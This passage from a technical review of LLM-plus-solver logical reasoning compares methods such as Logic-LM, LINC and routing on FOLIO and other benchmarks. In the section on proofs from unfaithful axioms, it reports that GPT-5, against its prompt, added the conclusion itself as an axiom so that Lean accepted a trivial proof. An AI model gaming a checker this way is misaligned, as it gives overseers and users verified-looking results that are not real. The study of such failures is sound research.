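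A language model can also judge translations by comparing the formulas with the text. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 do this with a list of error types, then checked 50 of its verdicts by hand. Claude had missed errors in six cases, and in others it had flagged formulas that were logically equivalent to correct ones. In one of the errors it missed, DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and had mentioned this reinterpretation in its reasoning.

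### Valid proofs from unfaithful axioms

Kim and colleagues tested whether models would distort a translation to get a proof. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the formulas and the proofs in Lean 4, a formal language with a program that checks proofs. The models did the deduction themselves, and Lean only checked it. An answer of Uncertain required no proof, so Lean could not verify those answers.

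Of the 303 problems, 203 came from FOLIO and 100 were three-to-five-step problems from the benchmark Multi-LogiEval. In the first setup, the model wrote the formulas and the proof in one pass. In the second, the model wrote the formulas in one call, then received them with the original text in another call and had to write the proof without changing them. In both setups, the model could revise its output after an error message, with up to three attempts per stage. The researchers ran each setup three times.

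| FOLIO | GPT-5, one pass | GPT-5, separate | DeepSeek-R1, one pass | DeepSeek-R1, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output accepted by Lean | 98.2% | 81.6% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| Accuracy on accepted outputs | 85.3% | 69.9% | 86.6% | 76.4% |
| Answers of Uncertain | 43.1% | 26.9% | 42.9% | 36.7% |
| Precision on definite answers | 93.8% | 70.5% | 93.9% | 78.2% |
| Same answer in all three runs | 93.6% | 71.9% | 92.1% | 68.3% |

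The accuracy figures leave out outputs that Lean rejected. If those outputs count as wrong, GPT-5 scored about 84% in one pass and 57% with the stages separated.

In one pass, the models seldom forced a proof. They answered Uncertain on 43% of the problems, although it is the correct answer for only 34%. The researchers also told the models which answer to prove and let them report failure. When told to prove True, GPT-5 reported failure on 66% of the FOLIO problems, close to the roughly 64% that have a different label. It still reported failure on 62% when given a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

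Claude Opus 4.5 judged the formulas faithful in 95 of 124 wrong definite answers from the one-pass experiments. But if the formulas are faithful and the proof is valid, the conclusion follows from the text. So in each of those 95 cases, either the answer key is wrong, the premises contradict one another, or the judge missed an error. For part of their analysis, the researchers excluded the seven FOLIO problems with contradictory premises and one whose label they considered wrong.

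Separating the stages caused a new problem. In 107 of its 909 attempts, GPT-5 added axioms while writing the proof, although the prompt told it not to change the axioms. After excluding two cases with faulty problems, the researchers had the judge classify the rest:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the text | 17 |
| Something with no basis in the text or common knowledge | 13 |
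| Axioms that caused a contradiction | 12 |
| Other errors | 2 |
| Faithful additions | 2 |

Lean cannot detect this because it never compares the axioms with the English text. It checks only whether the conclusion follows from the axioms in the file. Every statement follows from itself, so if the conclusion is one of the axioms, a one-line proof is valid. The researchers found the additions by comparing the file before and after the second stage.

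GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly when it could not find a proof. It added them on 88 problems, and on 73 of these it did so in some runs but not in others. Runs with additions took 2.06 attempts on average, versus 1.31 for other runs on the same problems. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked for a valid proof and its only example showed a successful one. The one-pass prompt also included an example with the answer Uncertain. The experiment therefore does not show that separating the stages was enough to cause the additions.

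The added axioms also don't explain all of GPT-5's errors. With the stages separated, GPT-5 gave 111 wrong definite answers on FOLIO over the three runs but added axioms in only 73 cases, so at least 38 of the wrong answers had another cause.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage. Its errors came from the translation itself, so comparing the two files could not reveal them. One problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule connecting a win in a city with a win at the games held there. The models handled this differently:

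- GPT-5 translated the premise as a win in Tokyo. It could not prove the conclusion, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered Uncertain, although Lean had accepted the proof.
- DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a win at the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning noted that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". It answered True, which matches the key.

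The less literal translation therefore leads to the answer marked correct. If readers may use the connection between Tokyo and the games, DeepSeek-R1's answer is reasonable, but its formula includes that assumption in a premise without stating it separately. Kim and colleagues give examples of such mistranslations but do not count them, so it is unclear how common they are.

Using a solver such as Prover9 in the second stage would rule out the kind of error GPT-5 made, because Prover9 does not add premises. But a mistranslated premise would be just as hard to detect.

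### Repair by error message

When the solver rejects a translation, Logic-LM sends the error message back to the model, whose repair can fix the syntax but introduce an error in meaning. *Logic-LM++* (Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna, 2024) gives an example from the FOLIO problem about Rose and Jerry. The first translation did not parse, and the repaired one parsed but changed "No young person teaches" to "all young people teach". The paper reports that Logic-LM's accuracy stops improving after a few rounds because the repaired formulas may not match the meaning of the text.

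Logic-LM++ adds the original problem to the prompt for repairing the formulas, and adds a further model call to compare the old and new versions with the problem text. If the new version doesn't capture the meaning better, the system goes back to the old one.

| GPT-4 on FOLIO | Execution rate | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the comparison | 85.8% | 79.9% |
| With the comparison | 86.7% | 85.8% |

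On 204 problems, this means that the number of translations that ran rose only from 175 to 177, while the number that gave the right answer rose from 140 to 152. The gain therefore came almost entirely from correcting what the translations meant. But GPT-4's overall score on ProofWriter did not change, at 79.7% with both systems, and GPT-3.5's score on FOLIO fell slightly, from 62.8% to 62.3%. The comparison also cannot help much when the first translation is far from the right one.

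Hoppe and colleagues tested feedback without such a comparison. They gave the model up to three attempts to correct its formulas, with a general error message, a specific one, or a specific one plus the warnings about names. All three kinds of feedback reduced syntax errors on the problems with irrelevant sentences, but none raised accuracy consistently.

| Model and problems | Accuracy, no feedback | Accuracy, specific error message | Accuracy, message and warnings |
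|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, original problems | 77% | 71% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Wikipedia sentences added | 72% | 70% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini, original problems | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini, FOLIO sentences added | 73% | 77% | 73% |

A higher execution rate after repair is not evidence of better translations. In the second row, the specific error message raised Llama's execution rate from 78% to 97%, but accuracy fell by 2 points. Under the formula for overall accuracy, guessing on the 22% of translations that failed without feedback contributed about 11 points, and the translations that ran contributed 61. With feedback, guessing contributed 1.5 points and the translations that ran contributed 68.5. If the translations that ran at the first attempt stayed the same, the repaired ones added 7.5 points from 19% of the problems. That means they were right only about 40% of the time,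 on yes-or-no questions where guessing is right half the time.

Stating the rules in advance did not help Qwen3-1.7B much either. Yu and colleagues added one of five short instructions to its prompt, such as to write every general rule with an explicit ∀. Accuracy fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of instruction and benchmark. The main exception was on ProofWriter, where the ∀ instruction raised accuracy by 8 points.

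The same instruction was more useful in training. Yu and colleagues trained the small model to imitate a larger one, Qwen3-4B, on translations that the small model had started itself. This raised the small model's ProofWriter accuracy by 23 points, or by 32 points if the larger model had the instruction about ∀ in its prompt. After training with the instruction, the share of translations with a missing ∀ fell from 29% to about 7%.

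### After the solver has answered

Even when the formulas are faithful and the solver is right, a system can report the wrong answer by misreading the solver's output. For example, when Z3 is given the premises and the negated conclusion, "unsatisfiable" means that they cannot all be true, so the correct label is True. It is easy to get this backwards in a program, but the resulting errors are systematic, so a few test problems with known answers will reveal them.

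Errors are less regular when a language model reports the result, a last step that Huang and Deng (2026) call narration in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. They gave five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters a formula and Z3's verdict on whether it was satisfiable, then asked them to state the conclusion. With neutral prompts, four of the models always reported the verdict correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. The models reversed it much more often when the input contained text written to mislead them, sometimes in the same answer that repeated it correctly.

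A model may also try to solve the problem again instead of reporting the solver's result. In a related test, DeepSeek-R1 8B tried to work out whether the formula was satisfiable and usually ran out of time. These formulas had at most ten variables and a yes-or-no answer, so the test is weak evidence of how models behave when they have to explain longer solver output.

Huang and Deng recommend that a program compute the final answer directly from the solver's verdict. This is simple when the labels are True, False and Uncertain, because fixed rules can assign them. The model can still write an explanation. For puzzles in which a model matches the solver's output to an answer option, an evaluator can save the output and the chosen option and compare them whenever the final answer is wrong.

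## Trials of systems that combine the two

In the LINC experiments, at least one of the two methods solved 161 of the 182 FOLIO problems. A system that always picked a correct method when there was one would therefore score 88.5%, which is called the oracle accuracy. Chain of thought, the better method, scored 75.3% alone. Real systems gain less than these 13 points because they have to choose between the methods without knowing the correct answer. The best results so far come from a design that keeps the model's definite answers and calls a prover only when the model answers Uncertain.

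### How much there is to gain

Only chain of thought was right on 29 of the 182 problems, and only LINC was right on 24. Both were right on 108. A system that picks the right method for a share *q* of the 53 problems where only one was right solves 108 + 53*q* problems in total. A system that picks at random would solve about 135, two fewer than chain of thought alone. The system has to pick correctly 55% of the time to match chain of thought, and at 75% it would solve about 148.

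Oracle accuracy also makes the second method look more useful than it is. If the imaginary chooser had only chain of thought and a random guess among the three labels, the guess would be right on about 15 of the 45 problems that chain of thought missed, and oracle accuracy would be 152 of 182, or 83.5%. LINC solved 24 of those 45 problems, about 9 more than guessing would.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HYBRIDMIND*, found almost the same ceiling with GPT-4o. On the 226 problems of FOLIO's test set, chain of thought solved 159, LINC solved 160, and at least one of them solved 199 (88.1%). Both methods missed the same 27 problems, compared with about 20 expected if their errors were unrelated.

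### Trusting the solver's definite answers

LINC answered True or False on 75 problems and was right on 70 of them, which suggests using its answer in those cases and chain of thought's answer in the rest. The combined score would depend on how many of the other 107 problems chain of thought solved. Olausson and colleagues' joint table does not show this number because it is not split by label.

The published figures imply that the rule would have solved between 140 and 148 problems (77% to 81%), which is 3 to 11 more than chain of thought alone. Of the 65 problems whose correct answer is Uncertain, LINC solved 62 and chain of thought 49, so 46 to 49 of them were solved by both. Both methods were right on 108 problems in total, so chain of thought also solved 59 to 62 of the 70 problems where LINC's definite answer was right. It could also have solved any number of the five problems where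 LINC's definite answer was wrong, which widens the range for the rule.

Most of the remaining gap to the oracle comes from 13 to 16 problems where LINC correctly answered Uncertain and chain of thought gave a definite answer. The rule uses the chain-of-thought answer in such cases. Using the solver's answer in all of them would have been worse, because chain of thought was right on 21 to 29 problems where it gave a definite answer and LINC did not.

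### Using a prover when the model is uncertain

*Prove What You Can* tests a close relative of this rule, which keeps the model's True and False answers and tries to improve only the Uncertain ones. Given the same pair of answers, the two rules differ only when the model and the solver give opposite definite answers, which is rare. The system works in three stages:

1. The model writes a proof as a list of steps, names the premises or earlier steps that each one depends on, and gives a verdict.
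2. The system translates each step separately, together with the sentences it depends on, and keeps the steps that Prover9 can prove.
3. If the verdict is Uncertain, Prover9 tries to prove the conclusion, and then its negation, from the premises and the kept steps. If it finds a proof, the system changes the label.

If every translation were faithful, the kept steps would add nothing, because by the Cut rule anything they help to prove would already follow from the premises. They help when translating the whole text loses something that translating a step separately preserves.

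| Mean accuracy of five models | FOLIO | ProverQA, hard problems | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 80.9% | 65.0% | 87.0% |
| LINC | 78.0% | 64.8% | 96.4% |
| Logic-LM | 83.1% | 73.9% | 81.6% |
| One translation of the whole problem | 77.5% | 71.5% | 97.2% |
| Combined system | 88.4% | 78.8% | 96.8% |

Across four benchmarks, the third stage corrected 326 wrong labels and made 19 correct ones wrong. On FOLIO, the prover added about 6 points to the 82.3% average accuracy of the model's own verdicts. With the combined system, three of the five models answered 161 of 182 questions correctly, the same as GPT-4's oracle score from 2023.

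The newer models' oracle score is 813 of the 910 pairs of answers described earlier, counting every pair in which either the model's verdict or a single translation was right. The combined system came close, with 804 right. It could in principle exceed the oracle score, because its extra steps can produce a proof that the single translation missed. The design suits these models because they now make few false claims and miss many proofs. GPT-4's errors were more mixed, so the same design would probably have helped it less.

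The system cannot correct a wrong definite answer. The models gave a definite answer on about 8% of the FOLIO problems whose correct answer is Uncertain. These roughly 26 cases make up about a quarter of the 106 remaining errors. The combined system does no better than whole-problem translation where that method already works well, as on ProofWriter.

On FOLIO, the combined system beat Logic-LM by an average of 5.3 points across models, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 8.5. It beat Logic-LM in all ten pairings of a model with FOLIO or ProverQA, but only one of those differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

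### Fallback

Logic-LM needs less computation because it runs chain of thought only when the solver rejects the formulas. In the test with GPT-4 on FOLIO, 32 of the system's 43 errors came from formulas that the solver ran, so even a perfect fallback method would not have corrected them.

The results that Pan and colleagues report for GPT-4 show how much depends on the execution rate:

| Benchmark | Translations that ran | Chain of thought alone | Logic-LM with fallback |
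|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | 99.0% | 68.1% | 79.7% |
| FOLIO | 79.9% | 70.6% | 78.9% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 32.6% | 35.1% | 43.0% |

On PrOntoQA, every translation ran in the solver, so the system never used chain of thought and scored more than 15 points lower than chain of thought did on its own. On AR-LSAT, about two thirds of the answers came from chain of thought, so the "symbolic" score mostly reflects chain-of-thought performance.

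The same weakness appears with newer models. In the table of five-model averages above, Logic-LM is the strongest of the older systems on FOLIO, but on ProofWriter it scores below both chain of thought and LINC. To fall back at the right times, the system would also need some way to detect formulas that run but have the wrong meaning.

### Voting across forms of reasoning

Zheng and colleagues' method, Mixture-of-Thought, trains one model to reason in ordinary language, in Python code and with truth tables. The model attempts 1,000 training problems in all three forms. The researchers keep solutions that have the right answer and the right format, train the model on them, and repeat this for two or three rounds. For a new problem, the trained model writes one solution in each form, and the majority label becomes the final answer.

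The method takes a vote across three forms of reasoning because the model was earlier found to solve many problems in only one of them. But the same model does the reasoning for all three votes, without a solver or code interpreter, so the votes can share a misreading of the text or an invalid step.

Most of the improvement came from training. Averaged over the two benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B scored 66.2% in its best form before training and 72.6% after it. Voting across the three forms raised this to 75.1%, but that score uses three outputs instead of one. Voting over three ordinary chains of thought raised the untrained model's score from 66.2% to 69.6%, so the 2.5-point gain from mixing forms is no larger than what repetition alone can provide.

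The FOLIO results make the gain look even less reliable. The trained model solved 154 of 203 problems in ordinary language and 159 with the vote. Zheng and colleagues' counts of overlapping solutions imply that at least two forms were right on exactly 154 problems. If the vote used the same outputs, the other five correct answers came from problems where the three forms gave three different labels and the system picked one at random. On ProofWriter, the vote solved about 16 more problems than ordinary language, and agreement between at least two forms on the right label could explain nine of them.

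A majority vote also usually fails on the problems that motivated the method, which only one form solves, because the other two forms outvote it. After training, 27 FOLIO problems were still of this kind. Voting works best when the forms are about equally accurate. With untrained Gemma 2 9B, ordinary language alone scored 69.5% on FOLIO, but the vote across all three forms scored 66.0% because the weaker code and truth-table answers often outvoted the ordinary-language ones.

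A test with equal numbers of outputs provides better evidence for mixing forms. Zheng and colleagues sampled between 3 and 24 outputs per problem from the trained Gemma model, either all in one form or divided among the three. The mixture had the highest accuracy at every number of outputs. This suggests that mixing forms improves accuracy beyond what repeated sampling achieves alone, at least in a model trained to use all three.

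### Choosing a method before solving

Routing means using the problem text to choose a method before running any. Han and colleagues tested eleven selectors that chose between chain of thought and LINC for each FOLIO problem. Some selectors were trained on problems labelled with a method that had solved them, and others were prompted models. GPT-4o then solved each problem with the chosen method.

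| Approach | Solved, of 226 |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 159 |
| LINC | 160 |
| Eight chains of thought with a vote | 167 |
| Best trained selector | 169 |
| Best prompted selector | 173 |
| Oracle | 199 |

The best selector, GPT-3.5 with two worked examples, chose correctly on 53 (67%) of the 79 problems that only one method solved. Without the examples, the same model's choices gave only 158 correct answers. The researchers compared all eleven selectors on the test set, so the best score is probably partly due to luck, and it beat voting by only six problems.

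On FOLIO, chain of thought solved 89 of 111 Wikipedia problems and 70 of 115 template problems, while LINC solved 80 of each, as calculated from the percentages for each kind. Using chain of thought for the Wikipedia problems and LINC for the template problems would have solved 169, the same number as the best trained selector. The template problems have longer proofs, so this fits the controlled experiments, in which proof length hurt chain of thought more. Users' questions aren't labeled by source, but a selector might use estimated proof length instead.

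Other routers choose among solvers. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) argues that each problem has a formal language that suits it best, such as Boolean constraints for ordering puzzles and first-order logic for syllogisms with complex quantifiers. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) describes a router that sends algebra to a computer algebra program and word problems to a small language model.

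In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) had a model identify the type of each problem and pass it to one of four solvers. With GPT-4o, the system chose the expected solver 98% of the time and scored 92.1% on a mixture of five datasets. Chain of thought scored 65.1%, or 70.7% when the prompt included the system's choice of solver as a hint.

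A router can achieve high accuracy just by recognising the dataset, since each dataset has one expected solver and its own style of question. High routing accuracy is also weak evidence that the solver will help. On FOLIO, Xu and colleagues' solver system scored 69.1%, while GPT-4o scored 76.0% by answering directly with the hint. Qwen2.5 7B chose the right solver for 97.7% of the mixed problems but solved only 12.6% of them, because its formulas were so often invalid. Its ordinary chain of thought solved 60.8%, so falling back on that when a formula was invalid would have helped far more than a better router.

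The comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same study looks unreliable. The model scored 7.8% on PrOntoQA when answering directly, while random guessing would score about 50%. Answers in the wrong format are a more plausible explanation than bad reasoning.

*SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) turns each problem's text into a graph of entities, rules and constraints. A router then uses the graph to choose among the solvers Z3, Prover9 and Pyke. The router chose the expected solver on 86% of 500 problems. Most of its errors were on PrOntoQA, where it often chose Prover9 instead of Pyke. This usually did no harm because either can solve those problems.

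SymbolLKG's average accuracy over five benchmarks is 78.7%, compared with 74.5% for Logic-LM and 69.6% for chain of thought. But all ten baseline scores are identical to the GPT-4 scores that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, while SymbolLKG runs on Llama 3.3 70B. Because the language model differs as well as the method, the comparison cannot isolate the contribution of the graph or the router. Despite its higher average, SymbolLKG scored below Logic-LM on FOLIO (71.4% against 78.9%) and ProofWriter (73.6% against 79.7%).

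### Formulas as an aid to the model

A model can also write formulas and then answer the question itself. *In the Mood for Inference* (Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds, 2025) tested this with Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model either chose a label directly or first wrote formulas for the two sentences it had to compare. The researchers also gave the formulas to Prover9.

In the table below, the first two columns of figures give the average accuracy across Entailment, Contradiction and Neutral. The last two leave out Neutral, the label a prover pipeline gives whenever it finds no proof.

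| Sentences about | Label only | Formulas first, model answers | Without Neutral: model answers | Without Neutral: Prover9 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 53% | 61% | 83% | 4% |
| Conditionals | 33% | 58% | 65% | 55% |
| Negation | 17% | 50% | 30% | 49% |
| Quantifiers | 57% | 61% | 77% | 44% |

Writing formulas raised the model's average on all four sets, even though nothing checked or used them formally. Prover9 did worse than the model on Entailment and Contradiction in three of the four sets, although its figures exclude formulas that caused an error. Noble and colleagues suspect that the formulas for the two sentences often shared no predicates. Such formulas could still direct the model's attention to the logical structure of the text.

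Some of the improvement may only reflect a change in which label the model tends to give. On the quantifier set, accuracy on contradictions rose from 3.5% to 82.5%, but accuracy on neutral pairs fell from 96.9% to 29.2%. The study also has no chain-of-thought condition, so ordinary reasoning before the label might have helped as much as the formulas did.

Results with stronger models are less encouraging. In the LINC experiments, GPT-4 did no better when it wrote formulas before its answer, and Han and colleagues dropped a similar method on FOLIO because the formulas interfered with GPT-4o's reasoning. Logic-of-Thought, which adds logical information to the prompt but leaves the reasoning in ordinary language, had a more favourable result. Zheng and colleagues list its score with GPT-4 as 88.2% on FOLIO and 72.0% on ProofWriter, using five outputs per problem. Models may benefit from a few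 logical relations stated in words but not from a full set of formulas, though these studies differ too much to settle that.

### Accepting only translations that pass a test

A combined system could rely on the solver only when there is independent evidence that the formulas match the text. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025), this evidence comes from concrete examples. For each constraint in the text, the language model describes situations that should satisfy or violate it, and the solver checks whether the formulas give the same results.

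For example, a boat that carries cars and sails at night should violate the premise that nothing that carries cars sails at night. The reversed formula, ∀x (SailsAtNight(x) → CarriesCars(x)), allows such a boat, so the test exposes the error. The system then returns the failed example to the model so that it can correct the formula. However, if the model misunderstood the premise, its examples may contain the same mistake.

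The paper reports nearly perfect accuracy on the problems the system accepts. Evaluating such a system requires both its accuracy on accepted problems and the share it accepts, because it could reach high accuracy by accepting only easy ones. Chain of thought could answer the problems the system rejects.

Another approach is to train a model to judge translations. According to *LEANGUARD* (2026), *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) develops such a judge to detect wrong formulas that don't change the solver's label. Amazon Web Services documents "automated reasoning checks" as part of its commercial Bedrock Guardrails product, but its results on deduction benchmarks are hard to find.

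### Cost and fair comparisons

Systems that combine methods usually need more model outputs per problem. These are approximate counts, before any retries:

| Design | Model outputs per problem |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 1 |
| Fallback after one translation | 1, or 2 if the formulas fail |
| Selector followed by one attempt | 2 |
| Vote across three forms | 3 |
| Prover for Uncertain answers | 1 for the proof, plus at least 1 translation per step |
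| LINC and chain of thought, ten votes each | 20 |

The number of outputs is only a rough measure of the work involved, because translating one sentence takes less computation than writing a long proof. Running time depends more on the language model than on the solver. SymbolLKG took an average of 122 seconds per logic problem, and calls to the language model took up more than 99% of that time.

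If the combined system gets several outputs and the baseline gets only one, a higher score shows that the whole system works better, but not that combining two kinds of reasoning is the reason. Voting over eight outputs raised GPT-4o's chain-of-thought score on FOLIO from 159 to 167, more than half of the best selector's gain. The main comparison in *Prove What You Can* has no voting baseline for chain of thought, so some of its 7.5-point lead might be achievable without a prover. Voting would not easily explain the whole lead, however, because the repairs came from proofs and 326 of them were right.

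In a fair trial, researchers would run every method on the same model and problems with a similar budget, and would choose the selector or rule before looking at the test answers. They would also publish the joint table split by label, so that anyone could calculate the score of a simple rule like the one above without rerunning the models.

### Signals a builder can use

Of the several warning signs visible without an answer key, two have been tested outside deduction benchmarks. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) presents VERIMED, a system that uses a solver to find contradictory requirements and to compare several translations of the same requirement. If the translations keep differing, VERIMED treats the requirement as ambiguous and uses a situation where they differ to help clarify the wording.

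In the table, "tested" means that a study tried the response as part of a working system, but did not necessarily isolate its effect. "Inferred" means that the response follows from the logic and the error analyses.

| Signal | Likely cause | Sensible response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver rejects the formulas | Syntax error | Retry with the error message, then use chain of thought | Tested by Pan and colleagues |
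| The solver gives a definite answer and the chain says Uncertain | The chain missed a proof, or the translation added or strengthened a premise | Take the solver's answer, and check the premises its proof used | Taking the answer: tested in *Prove What You Can*. Checking the premises: inferred |
| The solver returns Uncertain and the chain is definite | The translation lost information, the text omits an obvious fact, or the chain has a bad step | Keep the chain's answer provisionally, and look for a step that the text does not support | Keeping the answer: tested in *Prove What You Can*. Looking for the step: inferred |
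| The two give opposite definite answers | A reversed or strengthened premise, a bad step, or a text that contradicts itself | Withhold the answer, test the premises for consistency, and compare the proof with the chain | Inferred |
| The translated premises are inconsistent | An added or strengthened premise, or a contradictory text | Ignore the solver's label, find a small set of conflicting premises, and check those against the text | Detection and repair: tested on software requirements. Use in deduction: inferred |
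| Two translations of a sentence disagree | An ambiguous sentence or a translation error | Ask the user which reading is meant, or vote if nobody can be asked | Clarification: tested on software requirements. Voting on labels: tested by Olausson and colleagues |
| Both methods answer Uncertain | No proof exists, or both missed it | Search for countermodels to the conclusion and to its negation, and check them against the text | Inferred |
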